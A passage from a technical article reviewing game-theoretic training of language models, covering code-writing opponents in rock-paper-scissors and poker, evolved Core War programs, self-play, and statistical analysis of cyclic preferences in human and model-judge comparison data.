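Step 4 stops as soon as the program breaks even, so the program may be much weaker than a best response. Hennes and colleagues also tested a version without step 4 and another that replaced it with AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search that keeps modifying the highest-scoring programs. Each run lasted 20 iterations.

Their first test was a benchmark of 43 hand-written rock-paper-scissors bots, taken from international programming competitions. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and the score is wins minus losses. Playing at random scores zero on average against every bot, so a higher score requires finding patterns in an opponent's moves without becoming predictable. Some bots are easy to predict because they always play rock or follow the digits of pi. Others count the opponent's moves or predict the next one from the last few. The competition winners,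 Iocaine and Greenberg, run many predictors at once and follow whichever has worked best so far. The benchmark measures a player's average score, its worst result against any one bot, and the average minus the worst loss.

| Player | Average score | Worst loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO, code of five opponents, refined | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
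| CSRO, opponent summaries, no refinement | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| CSRO, no opponent information, no refinement | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B choosing each move | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |

The population's effect is clearest in the third and fourth rows, where summaries of the stored opponents left the average almost unchanged but cut the worst loss from 614 to 67. A program written without the summaries could beat most bots and still lose badly to one that predicted its moves.

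The comparison with neural networks is less informative, because those networks did worse than random play. Contextual regret minimisation, a self-play method that uses no language model, beat every version of CSRO on the combined score. The first row is the best of 14 versions, chosen by its results against the same 43 bots. Gemini may have seen similar programs in its training data. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that it probably knew strategies for the game, but note that it still had to respond to a new mixture of opponents each time.

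The second game was Leduc poker, played for 100 hands per match so that players could adapt. There were only three test opponents: one that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and one that plays a near-exact equilibrium of the single-hand game. CSRO with AlphaEvolve averaged 49.3 against them, compared with 39.8 for the equilibrium strategy and 13.3 for PSRO with neural networks. It did especially well against the player that always calls, winning 110 compared with the equilibrium strategy's 62.

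CSRO's worst result was a loss of 4.4 to the equilibrium player, which Hennes and colleagues treat as evidence of low exploitability. This is weak evidence, because an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit its opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, even a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium player. Training a new opponent to beat the CSRO programs, as researchers did in Go, would be a better test.

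### Programs that fight over memory

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, two or more assembly programs called warriors run in the same memory, and each tries to make the others crash. Some overwrite memory with instructions that stop any program that runs them, some copy themselves, and some search for their opponents before attacking. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved warriors by having GPT-4.1 mini write new ones and modify existing ones.

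Each round is a search for a warrior that does well in a shared battle with the champions of the last K rounds. The search keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, classified by how many parallel processes it starts and how much memory it uses. The overall winner becomes the next champion and then stays fixed. With K = 1, each champion has to beat only its predecessor, as in vanilla self-play. With a full history, every past champion takes part in the battle, so the method resembles fictitious play more than PSRO, which would weight the past champions by an equilibrium.

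Kumar and colleagues ran the process from 96 different human-written warriors and counted the cycles of three champions. Increasing the history length K from 1 to 10 reduced the total number of cycles by 77%. Because this comparison varies the history length within one method, it is direct evidence that a stored population reduces cycling. More draws between champions could account for part of the drop, since a cycle needs three decisive results.

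The setup may also have made cycles unusually easy at K = 1. Every round's search started from all the earlier champions, whatever the value of K. If an old champion could beat the latest one, it could win the new round unchanged, because at K = 1 the latest champion was the only opponent.

Champions became stronger at every history length, including K = 1, beating or drawing with a growing share of 317 unseen human warriors. Cycles and overall progress occurred together, as they did with the StarCraft agent trained by self-play. Champions from different runs also gradually behaved more alike, although their code did not become more similar. This convergence in behavior fits the narrow upper part of the spinning top, but Kumar and colleagues describe the trend as weak and visible only across many runs.

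Training against one fixed opponent produced specialists. The researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. At least one evolved warrior could beat or draw with each of 96.3% of the human-written warriors, but a single evolved warrior could do so against only 27.9% of them on average.

### Self-play against fixed opponents

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game without storing any opponents. One network played both sides and learned from both sides' moves. Training tracked the average result separately for each side, so that the advantage of moving first didn't count as skill. Without separate averages, the models stopped writing out their reasoning.

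The researchers compared self-play with training against three fixed opponents. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. The model trained against Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved at first and then levelled off. Its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. At the same steps, the self-play model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

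Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as exploitation of a fixed opponent and the steady win rate in self-play as continued learning, but the win rates alone don't establish either. Real improvement would also raise the win rate against Gemini, and a model that had stopped learning would still win about half its games against its recent self. The final model would beat the first about 80% of the time if the small leads in self-play added up as Elo ratings assume, but it would have no advantage over the first if the same leads formed a cycle.

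The better evidence comes from reasoning tests outside the games. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, while imitating a stronger model's games raised it to 39.7%. A model that had already trained on reasoning problems gained only 1.4 points from self-play. Since the aim was better reasoning, a cycle among tic-tac-toe strategies would matter less here than a cycle in StarCraft, as long as playing still improved the model's reasoning. The experiments compare self-play with training against single fixed opponents, but they don't test whether training against a mixture of past models would work better.

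### The cost of keeping opponents

A population can store each opponent as an adapter instead of a full copy of the model. An adapter leaves the model's parameters fixed and stores a small correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 needs 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1/128 as many. If the same ratio held for the whole model, an opponent based on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 125 megabytes instead of 16 gigabytes. An opponent written as code can be smaller still. The best rock-paper-scissors program from CSRO has about 340 lines of Python, or roughly 15 kilobytes.

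| Stored opponent | Approximate size | Cost of playing a game |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model | 16 GB | The copy must be in memory and generate every move |
| Rank-16 adapter | 125 MB | The same amount of generation, with one base model shared by all opponents |
| Program | 15 KB | Almost nothing |

Running the opponents usually takes more computation than creating them. After 20 iterations, CSRO has 21 programs and 210 pairings to test. If language models chose the moves instead, a single 1,000-round match for each pairing would take 420,000 model calls. Writing the programs takes at most 220 calls with ten refinements per iteration, not counting any calls to summarize opponents. AlphaEvolve needs more. MNPO also avoids most of the computation needed for play, but it does so by having past models only compute the probabilities of answers that the current model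 has already written.

The forms of population that take fewer resources restrict which opponents it can contain. Adapters on one base model may share its weaknesses, as both copies of KataGo did when they misjudged the same circular groups of stones. Short programs suit games with simple observations, and Hennes and colleagues leave open whether CSRO could handle a game like StarCraft. For open-ended questions, an opponent must be able to write a plausible answer to any prompt, which in practice requires another language model.

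## Cycles in human and model preference data

Research on preference games usually starts from the claim that people's preferences between answers contain cycles. An observed cycle only weakly supports this claim because it can have several causes. A judge may have made a mistake on one pair. One person may weigh the same qualities differently depending on which two answers they are comparing. Several people may each rank the answers consistently but disagree with one another, as in the three-voter majority cycle. Or the dataset may combine comparisons that used different criteria, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for the next.

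### How error imitates a cycle

Suppose a judge compares each pair of three answers once. The three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction. If the answers are equally good and the judge chooses at random, the result is a cycle 25% of the time.

Cycles are almost as common when the answers differ a little. If three answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A beats C 69% of the time. With one vote per pair, the chance of a cycle is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31 in one direction and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69 in the other, or about 11% each. The votes therefore form a cycle about 22% of the time, although the underlying preferences are transitive.

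Suppose a more reliable judge compares three answers that have a true order, and gets each pairwise comparison wrong independently with probability ε. The chance of a cycle is then ε(1 − ε), so a judge who errs 10% of the time produces a cycle in 9% of such groups.

The chance of at least one cycle also rises quickly with the number of answers.

| Equally good answers | Chance of at least one cycle with one random vote per pair |
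|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.99% |

A report that half of all prompts contain a cycle therefore means little without the number of answers per prompt.

### What it takes to establish a cycle

Collecting more votes per pair and taking the majority reduces false cycles but does not eliminate them. With 25 votes per pair, the majorities in the Bradley–Terry example still form a cycle about 4% of the time. If the answers are equally preferred, the majorities form a cycle 25% of the time for any odd number of votes, because each majority is equally likely to go either way.

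Researchers therefore have to show that each of the three majorities is too large to be due to chance. If each answer truly beats the next 60% of the time, about 240 votes per pair give an 80% chance that all three majorities pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. If each wins two-thirds of the time, about 80 votes per pair are enough. These figures assume independent votes. Researchers also need the same people to vote repeatedly on all three pairs to find out whether individuals have cyclic preferences or only the group does.

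Three conditions help to narrow down the cause. In the table, P(A ≻ B) is the probability that A beats B.

| Condition | Requirement | What a violation rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) are at least ½, so is P(A ≻ C) | Majorities without a cycle |
| Triangle inequality | P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2 | Any mixture of consistent rankings |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | If P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ C) are at least ½, P(A ≻ C) is at least as large as the larger of them | One score per answer plus independent random error |

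The triangle inequality holds for mixtures because a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. In the three-voter majority cycle, each comparison has a probability of two-thirds. The three probabilities sum to exactly 2, so these preferences satisfy the triangle inequality but violate weak stochastic transitivity.

If a three-answer cycle comes only from disagreement between people with consistent rankings, its three win rates add up to at most 200%, so the narrowest majority is at most two-thirds. The three-answer example used to test COMAL has win rates of 90%, 90% and 80%, which add up to 260%, so no population of people with consistent rankings could produce it.

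Strong stochastic transitivity can fail without any cycle. In Bertrand and colleagues' example of a transitive but non-additive game, agent 1 beats agent 3 in 60% of games, but strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 95%.

### Cycles within one person

The psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the classic evidence that one person can have cyclic preferences. He offered students five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed by 1/24 in probability and 25 cents in payoff. The students saw the probabilities as sectors of a wheel, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to notice, and they tended to choose the higher payoff. But they tended to choose the better chance between the two extreme gambles, where the difference in probability was obvious, and this completed a cycle.

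Tversky selected eight of eighteen students after a preliminary session and had them compare each pair of gambles 20 times. Most showed the predicted cycles. The experiment shows that such cycles can occur, but it provides little evidence of how common they are, because Tversky designed the gambles to produce them and chose the students most likely to show them.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober questioned even the first conclusion. A student who sometimes cares more about the payoff and sometimes more about the probability could violate weak stochastic transitivity while having a consistent ranking at every moment. They reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that a mixture of consistent rankings could explain the choices in many of the studies.

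In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2022), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani used response times to try to separate preference from error, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Among the sets of options for which the method could establish people's preferences, 19% in one dataset and 14% in the other were non-transitive. The researchers conclude that no model with one noisy utility per option can explain these cases. Some cycles in individuals' choices therefore probably reflect real preferences, though many do not.

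### Human comparisons of language-model answers

There is very little direct evidence of cycles in people's comparisons of language-model answers. Measuring cycles requires at least three answers to the same prompt and many votes on every pair, but datasets of human comparisons often have only two answers per prompt.

MT-Bench comes closer, with answers from six models to each of 80 questions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used its human judgements, 1,689 of which concern the first turn of the conversation. Six answers make 15 pairs per question, or 1,200 in all. That gives about 1.4 judgements per pair, far fewer than the 80 or more needed to establish even a fairly strong cycle.

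Papers on language models nevertheless often describe cycles in human preferences as an established fact. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean preference data, calls human preferences "often intransitive", citing earlier work. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, cite Alós-Ferrer and colleagues and a general survey of the problems of RLHF. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, cite Tversky and studies of voting. The cited work makes cycles plausible, but evidence from gambles and elections doesn't show how often they occur between answers to a prompt.

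Disagreement between people is easier to document, but it doesn't have to produce cycles. If a large group of people each chose one of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle about 9% of the time. People usually share some standards, such as preferring correct answers to wrong ones, which would tend to make cycles rarer.

### Language models as judges

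Researchers have measured cycles more often in language models' judgments than in people's, because a model can easily compare every pair of answers. Tripathi and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models as judges on UltraFeedback, a dataset with several language models' answers to each prompt. The 8-billion-parameter judge made intransitive choices in 10.8% of samples, and the 70-billion-parameter judge in 7.6%. When the judges considered only how well the answers followed instructions, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%. Tripathi and colleagues also examined HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, but their table gives rates only for UltraFeedback.

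These rates may include some ties, because Tripathi and colleagues counted every case in which A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C. Even if every case were a full three-way cycle, independent errors on about 12% and 8% of comparisons would be enough to explain the rates. Errors of this size are unsurprising for UltraFeedback. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that GPT-4 often gave two answers in the dataset identical scores, and that humans agreed with its labels only 59% to 68% of the time.

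Other errors are systematic. In the main experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, a language model rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its content. Judges that compared two answers then switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases, while judges that scored each answer separately did so in 9%. In another test, both answers followed the instructions equally well, but judges comparing them declared a tie at most 7% of the time.

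A judge like this could produce the same kind of cycle as Tversky's students. Suppose correctness falls slightly from A to B and again from B to C, while the style becomes more confident. If the judge overlooks small differences in correctness, it chooses by style, preferring B to A and C to B. But the difference in correctness between A and C is large enough to notice, so it prefers A to C. The same cycle would appear each time the comparisons were repeated, and it would be statistically significant. Tripathi and colleagues did not test whether style caused the cycles they counted.

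### Five attributes voting on HelpSteer2

Pásztor and colleagues report cycles for 57% of prompts on HelpSteer2, measured with reward models rather than human judges. Human annotators had rated the dataset's answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each attribute, treating lower complexity and verbosity as better. They then used the five models' votes to compare every pair among 20 new answers to each prompt.

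Each reward model ranks the answers without cycles, so the cycles come from disagreement between attributes. Majority cycles among people arise the same way, but here the votes come from equally weighted reward models, each representing a quality that one person might balance against the others in a single judgement. The reward models matched the human ratings on only 59% to 78% of validation pairs, so part of their disagreement is probably error. Repeating the votes would not remove this error, because each model always gives the same answer the same score.

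The 57% share of prompts with at least one cycle also depends on the large number of answers. Twenty answers form 1,140 groups of three, and five random rankings would make about 79 of these groups cyclic on average. In the experiment, 77% of prompts had fewer than ten cycles of any length, so the reward models agreed much more than random rankings would.

### Removing cycles from the judgements

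Cycles are easier to interpret as errors when a question has a correct answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, had GPT-4o compare ten answers to each problem in two benchmarks. Its choices contained a cycle for 64% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 38% of the problems in MATH.

Near-ties could explain even the higher figure. If four of the ten answers were equally good and the judge chose between them at random, 62.5% of problems would have a cycle even if every other comparison was right. Such a tie could easily occur if several programs all worked or all failed. With no ties, an independent error rate of 2.8% per comparison would also produce a cycle in about 64% of problems.

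Hu and colleagues treat cycles as noise and remove them in three steps:

1. Combine the choices of several judges, so that each pair has a winner and a margin.
2. Delete comparisons with as little total margin as possible until no cycle remains. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so they use an approximation.
3. Rank each answer by how many others it beats directly or through a chain of wins.

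They used this method to choose the best of ten answers from Qwen2-72B, with three smaller models as judges. Removing cycles from the judges' combined preferences raised the average score on five benchmarks from 54.87% to 56.05%. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, it raised the average from 53.07% to 55.02%.

The gain suggests that many of the cycles were errors, at least on tasks with correct answers. The ranking rule may also explain part of it. Every answer in a cycle can reach the same answers through a chain of wins, so counting reachable answers leaves them tied. If the version without cycle removal used the same rule, it would often have had to break ties arbitrarily. However, the full method also beat a baseline without this problem, counting the judges' votes, which gave 53.73%.

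Better results after cleaning preference data don't prove that every deleted cycle was a mistake. When comparisons form a cycle, *Skywork-Reward-V2* corrects or gives less weight to those that contradict a reward model aligned with human judgements. A reward model's scores cannot form a cycle, so this procedure would also remove real cycles. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that deleting pairs that contradict a reward model improved language models on almost all benchmarks, but this filter removes unusual preferences as well as errors.

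### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a language model behaves as if it contained several consistent orderings and used one of them for each choice. They attribute many inconsistencies to this behavior rather than to random errors or truly cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues explained Tversky's data in a similar way.

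One study tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger of two US cities, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four wordings of the question, several times each.

The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then simulated choices from a single noisy ordering to see how large a shortfall chance would produce. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case, and the inconsistencies remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. The test rules out a single ordering with independent noise, but choices can violate the strong condition without forming a cycle. The paper does report one clear cycle, in which OpenAI's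 GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

To look for hidden orderings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. The mixture picks ordering k with probability πₖ, and item i then beats item j with probability

αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)

Here θᵢₖ is item i's score in ordering k, σ is the logistic function, and αₖ is the probability of choosing at random. A mixture of these orderings can contain a cycle even though no single ordering does.

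A mixture of orderings fitted to human answers to the car dilemmas gave 59% of the weight to an ordering that protected children and pregnant women, and 26% to one that protected doctors and executives. A third ordering had the remaining 15%. This is evidence that people disagree systematically about moral dilemmas, but it does not establish a majority cycle. A single ordering was enough to fit the answers from Google's Gemma 4 31B, and it resembled the most common human one.

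To check that the extra orderings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices between them. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. Its advantage was largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives. It was small or absent for jokes and cities, even though the fits for most of the models there had several orderings.

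The orderings may not correspond to different values. Denver ranks 19th by population, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like several orderings, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models. In simulations, their method recovered up to four orderings reliably but did worse with five, so the highest estimate, 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 on the car dilemmas, is less certain.

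### The General Preference Model

A preference model that reads two answers together can express cycles, but ranking ten answers this way takes 45 comparisons, or 90 if it reads each pair in both orders. The General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, processes each answer only once. It gives every answer a list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each answer y has two numbers, (y₁, y₂), and the log-odds that y beats z are

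s(y, z) = y₁z₂ − y₂z₁

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so the model can never contradict itself about a pair.

If the vectors have length 1, they are points on a circle, and s is the sine of the angle from y to z. Each answer beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability σ(0.87), or about 70%. This is the disc game from the spinning-top experiments. If the second number is the same constant for every answer, the formula reduces to a difference in scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. With more numbers per answer, s adds up the scores from several such circles, and the model can adjust the weight of each circle to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough numbers, the method can represent any table of preferences.

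UltraFeedback rates responses separately for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following, so switching criteria between comparisons can produce cycles. For example, one pair can be judged on honesty, the next on truthfulness and the last on helpfulness. On four datasets of cycles built this way, the general preference model (GPM) predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% correctly.

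Zhang and colleagues compare the reward model's results to random guessing, but no set of scores can match more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle. The reward model's accuracy therefore couldn't exceed 66.7%, and three of the four results came close to that. The test comparisons also involved answers that the models had seen in training, in different pairs. The experiment shows that GPM can store cycles, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences contain them, because the researchers built the cycles themselves.

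GPM also raised the average score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, and two answers cannot form a cycle, so the improvement must come from something other than modeling cycles.

The effect on trained language models was mixed. After three rounds of SPPO with 2-billion-parameter preference models, the language model trained with GPM had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the one trained with the Bradley–Terry model (45.6% against 42.1%). But its answers were 17% longer, and its length-controlled win rate was lower (36.1% against 40.0%). The pattern was the same with 8-billion-parameter preference models.

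### Separating scores from cycles

Huang and colleagues point out that GPM cannot always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. In the two-number version, an answer can beat only those in the half circle ahead of it, and no half circle contains a whole cycle. Larger vectors can represent some of these cases, but for any fixed size there are cycles for which no vector can represent such an answer.

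Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary score r to the cyclic part:

log-odds that y beats z = r(y) − r(z) + s(y, z)

If s always lies between −1 and 1, an answer that scores 2 points higher than the others wins at least 73% of the time, whatever the cycle looks like.

Huang and colleagues again made test data from UltraFeedback, with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beat all of them. During training, accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the best answer, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC learned to recognise the best answer faster than the version of GPM that uses four numbers per answer, and it ended with higher accuracy. The version of GPM that uses two numbers failed to learn the cycle. Like the earlier test, this one measures whether models can learn constructed cycles.

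On RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four answers, HRC beat the best alternative by 1.23 points with Gemma 2B and 0.85 points with Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues emphasise its results on questions with several equally valid answers, but with Llama the scores of 74.51% and 73.53% correspond to 76 and 75 correct out of 102. Removing one of HRC's design features also raised its average in some runs, once to 71.25%, above the full model's best result of 70.95% with Llama. Differences this small are weak evidence that the benchmark contains cyclic preferences.

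The size of HRC's cyclic part cannot measure how common cycles are either. The transitive and cyclic parts separate cleanly only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise, some answers do better than others on average in the cyclic part, and the score should capture that difference instead. In the model trained on Gemma 2B, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the transitive signal.

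They also used HRC to train language models with a variant of SPPO that changes the weights of the two parts over time. In round t, the scores have weight 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part has weight 1 − 1/√t. The first round doubles the scores and ignores the cyclic part, whose weight rises to 0.29 in the second round and 0.42 in the third. With Gemma 2B as the preference model, this schedule gave a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 1.75 points higher than with both weights fixed at 1.

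## How strategic cycles and preference cycles compare

A cycle among StarCraft II armies and a cycle among answers to a prompt can have the same win rates, so an algorithm that uses only win rates treats them alike. The win rates don't show what causes the cycle or what happens after training. The table separates disagreement between people from a judge's mistakes because the two need different remedies.

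| | Cycles between game strategies | Cycles from disagreement between people | Cycles from a judge's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Each strategy has a weakness that another exploits | Groups rank the answers differently | The judge gets some comparisons wrong |
| Will anyone exploit a weakness after training? | Yes, any opponent who finds it and wants to win | Rarely, though a competing developer might | Possibly, if later training uses the same judge |
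| Are payoffs fixed and measurable? | Yes, the rules decide and more games give a better estimate | More votes give a better estimate, but the result depends on whom one asks | Repeating the question doesn't correct a consistent bias |
| Do cycles shrink as skill grows? | In sampled board games, above middling strength; not in Colonel Blotto | Not necessarily, since better writing doesn't settle a difference in taste | Probably, if the judge's skill grows |
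| What does a mixture do? | It stops an opponent from predicting the next move | It gives users different answers by chance | It can give bad answers a large share |

### Three groups and three answers

Suppose three equal groups of users rank the answers x, y and z as follows.

| Group | Ranking | If the model always answers x | If the model knows the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z | First choice | x |
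| 2 | y, z, x | Last choice | y |
| 3 | z, x, y | Second choice | z |

As in the earlier three-voter cycle, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two votes to one. The equilibrium strategy gives each answer a third of the time and wins half the votes on average against any rival.

A policy that knows the group gives each user their favourite. Against a rival that always answers x, it ties in group 1 and wins in groups 2 and 3, for an average score of (½ + 1 + 1)/3, or five sixths. It scores the same against y, z or any mixture of the three. This doesn't contradict the minimax theorem, because the limit of one half applies only when both players have the same information, and two policies that both know the group do tie.

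The equal mixture pleases no more people than always answering x. Either way, a third of users get their first choice, a third their second and a third their last. The mixture only changes who gets which, so group 2 no longer gets its last choice every time. It also prevents any rival from winning a majority.

### The case for game methods

The votes define a symmetric zero-sum game whatever the reasons behind them, so the theorems about such games apply in full, including those about training. Self-play on these votes can cycle even if no user is trying to exploit the model, so a developer who wants the equilibrium needs the same fixes that strategic cycles require.

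The equilibrium also exists when no answer beats all the others. In the example, two thirds of users would vote to replace any single answer with another. Swamy and colleagues argue that a mixture can't make everyone happy all the time, but avoids making a large part of the population consistently unhappy. The guarantee of half the votes is also useful in practice if developers compare models by vote or compete for the same users.

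Another argument for the equilibrium is that it remains consistent when datasets are combined. If a mixture wins at least half the votes against every rival in each of two populations, it also does so in the combined population, because its combined vote share is an average of the two. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof that no deterministic rule can have this property along with several other desirable ones. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) adds that people who are indifferent and choose at random don't change the equilibrium, since they add equally to both sides.

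*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that a language model often produces near-copies of the same answer, and that these can also change a reward model's scores. Suppose the three groups also see a paraphrase of y that they like exactly as much as y. If the training data contain every pair equally often, x now wins 56% of its comparisons on average, y and its paraphrase 50% each, and z 44%. The reward model therefore ranks x first, although no group's preferences have changed. The equilibrium avoids this weakness because x and z keep a third each, and the two versions of y share the remaining third.

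### The case against

Anyone can train an adversary against a published Go program, as researchers did with KataGo, and randomising makes a player harder to exploit because the opponent can't predict its moves. A person who asks for a summary isn't trying to exploit the model and gains nothing from its unpredictability. Chawla and colleagues note that each user receives a single sampled response. A user in group 2 who gets x has received their last choice, and is no better off because the model would have given someone else y.

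The equilibrium also protects minorities less than it does in the three-group example. If there are only two answers, and 51% of people prefer y while 49% prefer z, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to answer y every time. Swamy and colleagues criticise reward models because, when people are evenly divided, a small error in the scores can make the trained model give one answer almost exclusively. But a preference model that estimates 51% instead of 50% also shifts the equilibrium to a single answer. Munos and colleagues use a cycle of three answers to illustrate the argument that Nash learning suits diverse preferences. That argument depends on the preferences forming a cycle or an exact tie, so it doesn't apply to the minority in an ordinary disagreement.

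Mixing does the most harm when the cycle comes from error. Suppose answer x is truly better than y, and y better than z. A judge chooses correctly between x and y, and between y and z, 90% of the time, but prefers z to x 60% of the time because z sounds more confident. The equilibrium is then 44% x, 11% y and 44% z, so the worst answer is as common as the best. A reward model does better here because it cannot represent a cycle. If fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, it would rank the answers correctly, since x wins 65% of its comparisons, y 50% and z 35%.

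Hu, Zhang and colleagues removed cycles from judges' choices by deleting the comparison with the smallest margin. Doing the same with this judge would also restore the right order. In the three-group example, the three margins are equal, so the procedure would have to arbitrarily choose which comparison to delete and ignore what two thirds of the people said about it. Win rates alone are sometimes enough to distinguish a judge's error from disagreement between people. This judge's three win rates around the cycle add up to 240%, and the total can't exceed 200% for people with consistent rankings. But an error that leaves the total below 200% would look just like disagreement.

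### Asking the user

The model sometimes already has information about the user, either from a prompt that mentions the user is a nurse or wants a short answer, or from a regular user's past choices. A new user's first prompt may reveal nothing. The developer also needs training data that link each vote to something the model will later know about a user. A dataset that records only which answer won may show a cycle, but not which group each voter belongs to.

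In the three-group example, the model can identify a user's group with only 1.67 questions on average. It first asks whether the user prefers x or y. Users who choose y are in group 2. The model asks the rest whether they prefer x or z, which separates group 1 from group 3. Even if the model asks only the first question and gives each user the answer they chose, it wins at least two thirds of the votes against any single answer.

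Guessing the group helps too, even if the guesses are often wrong. If the model guesses correctly with probability q and its mistakes fall evenly on the other two groups, it wins

1/3 + q/2

of the votes against any single answer. Guessing at random (q = 1/3) gives 50%, like the equilibrium, and an accuracy of 60% gives 63%. If the mistakes fall mostly on one group, however, that group may keep getting answers it dislikes while the average looks good.

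Real prompts allow far more than three answers, and users don't fall into three known groups. Asking users what they prefer takes up their time, and recording their preferences creates a privacy risk. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) consider it prohibitively expensive to train a separate model for every user. A single model that reads a description of the user avoids that expense, but it still needs the description and the data to learn from.

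Cai and Zheng propose letting users choose from several answers instead. They prove that a model can offer k answers so that, whatever single answer a rival gives, at least k/(k + 1) of users find one of the k at least as good. No method can guarantee a larger share in general. The guaranteed share is two thirds with two answers and 90% with nine.

If 60% of users prefer y and 40% prefer z, the Nash policy gives y every time, so drawing a second answer from it doesn't help users who prefer z. For k draws, Cai and Zheng replace the two-player game with one for k + 1 players, in which a player wins only if the user strictly prefers its answer to all the others. When k is 2, the symmetric equilibrium of this game gives y 55% of the time and z 45% on each draw. Over two draws, users who prefer y see it at least once 80% of the time, and users who prefer z see it at least once 70% of the time.

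The policy is harder to find than a two-player equilibrium. Cai and Zheng show that if gradient-based self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, but there is no general proof that it converges with three or more players. Users also have to read several answers or rely on another model to choose for them.

### Stackelberg learning from human feedback

In Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF), which Pásztor and colleagues propose as an alternative to both reward models and Nash learning, the players move one after the other. A leader answers the prompt. A follower sees the prompt and that answer, and tries to write one that people prefer. The leader maximises, and the follower minimises,

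P(leader's answer ≻ follower's answer) − β₁ KL(leader, r₁) + β₂ KL(follower, r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reference policies and β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the penalties. For any given answer y, the follower's best policy is

ω(y′ | y) ∝ r₂(y′ | y) · exp(P(y′ ≻ y)/β₂)

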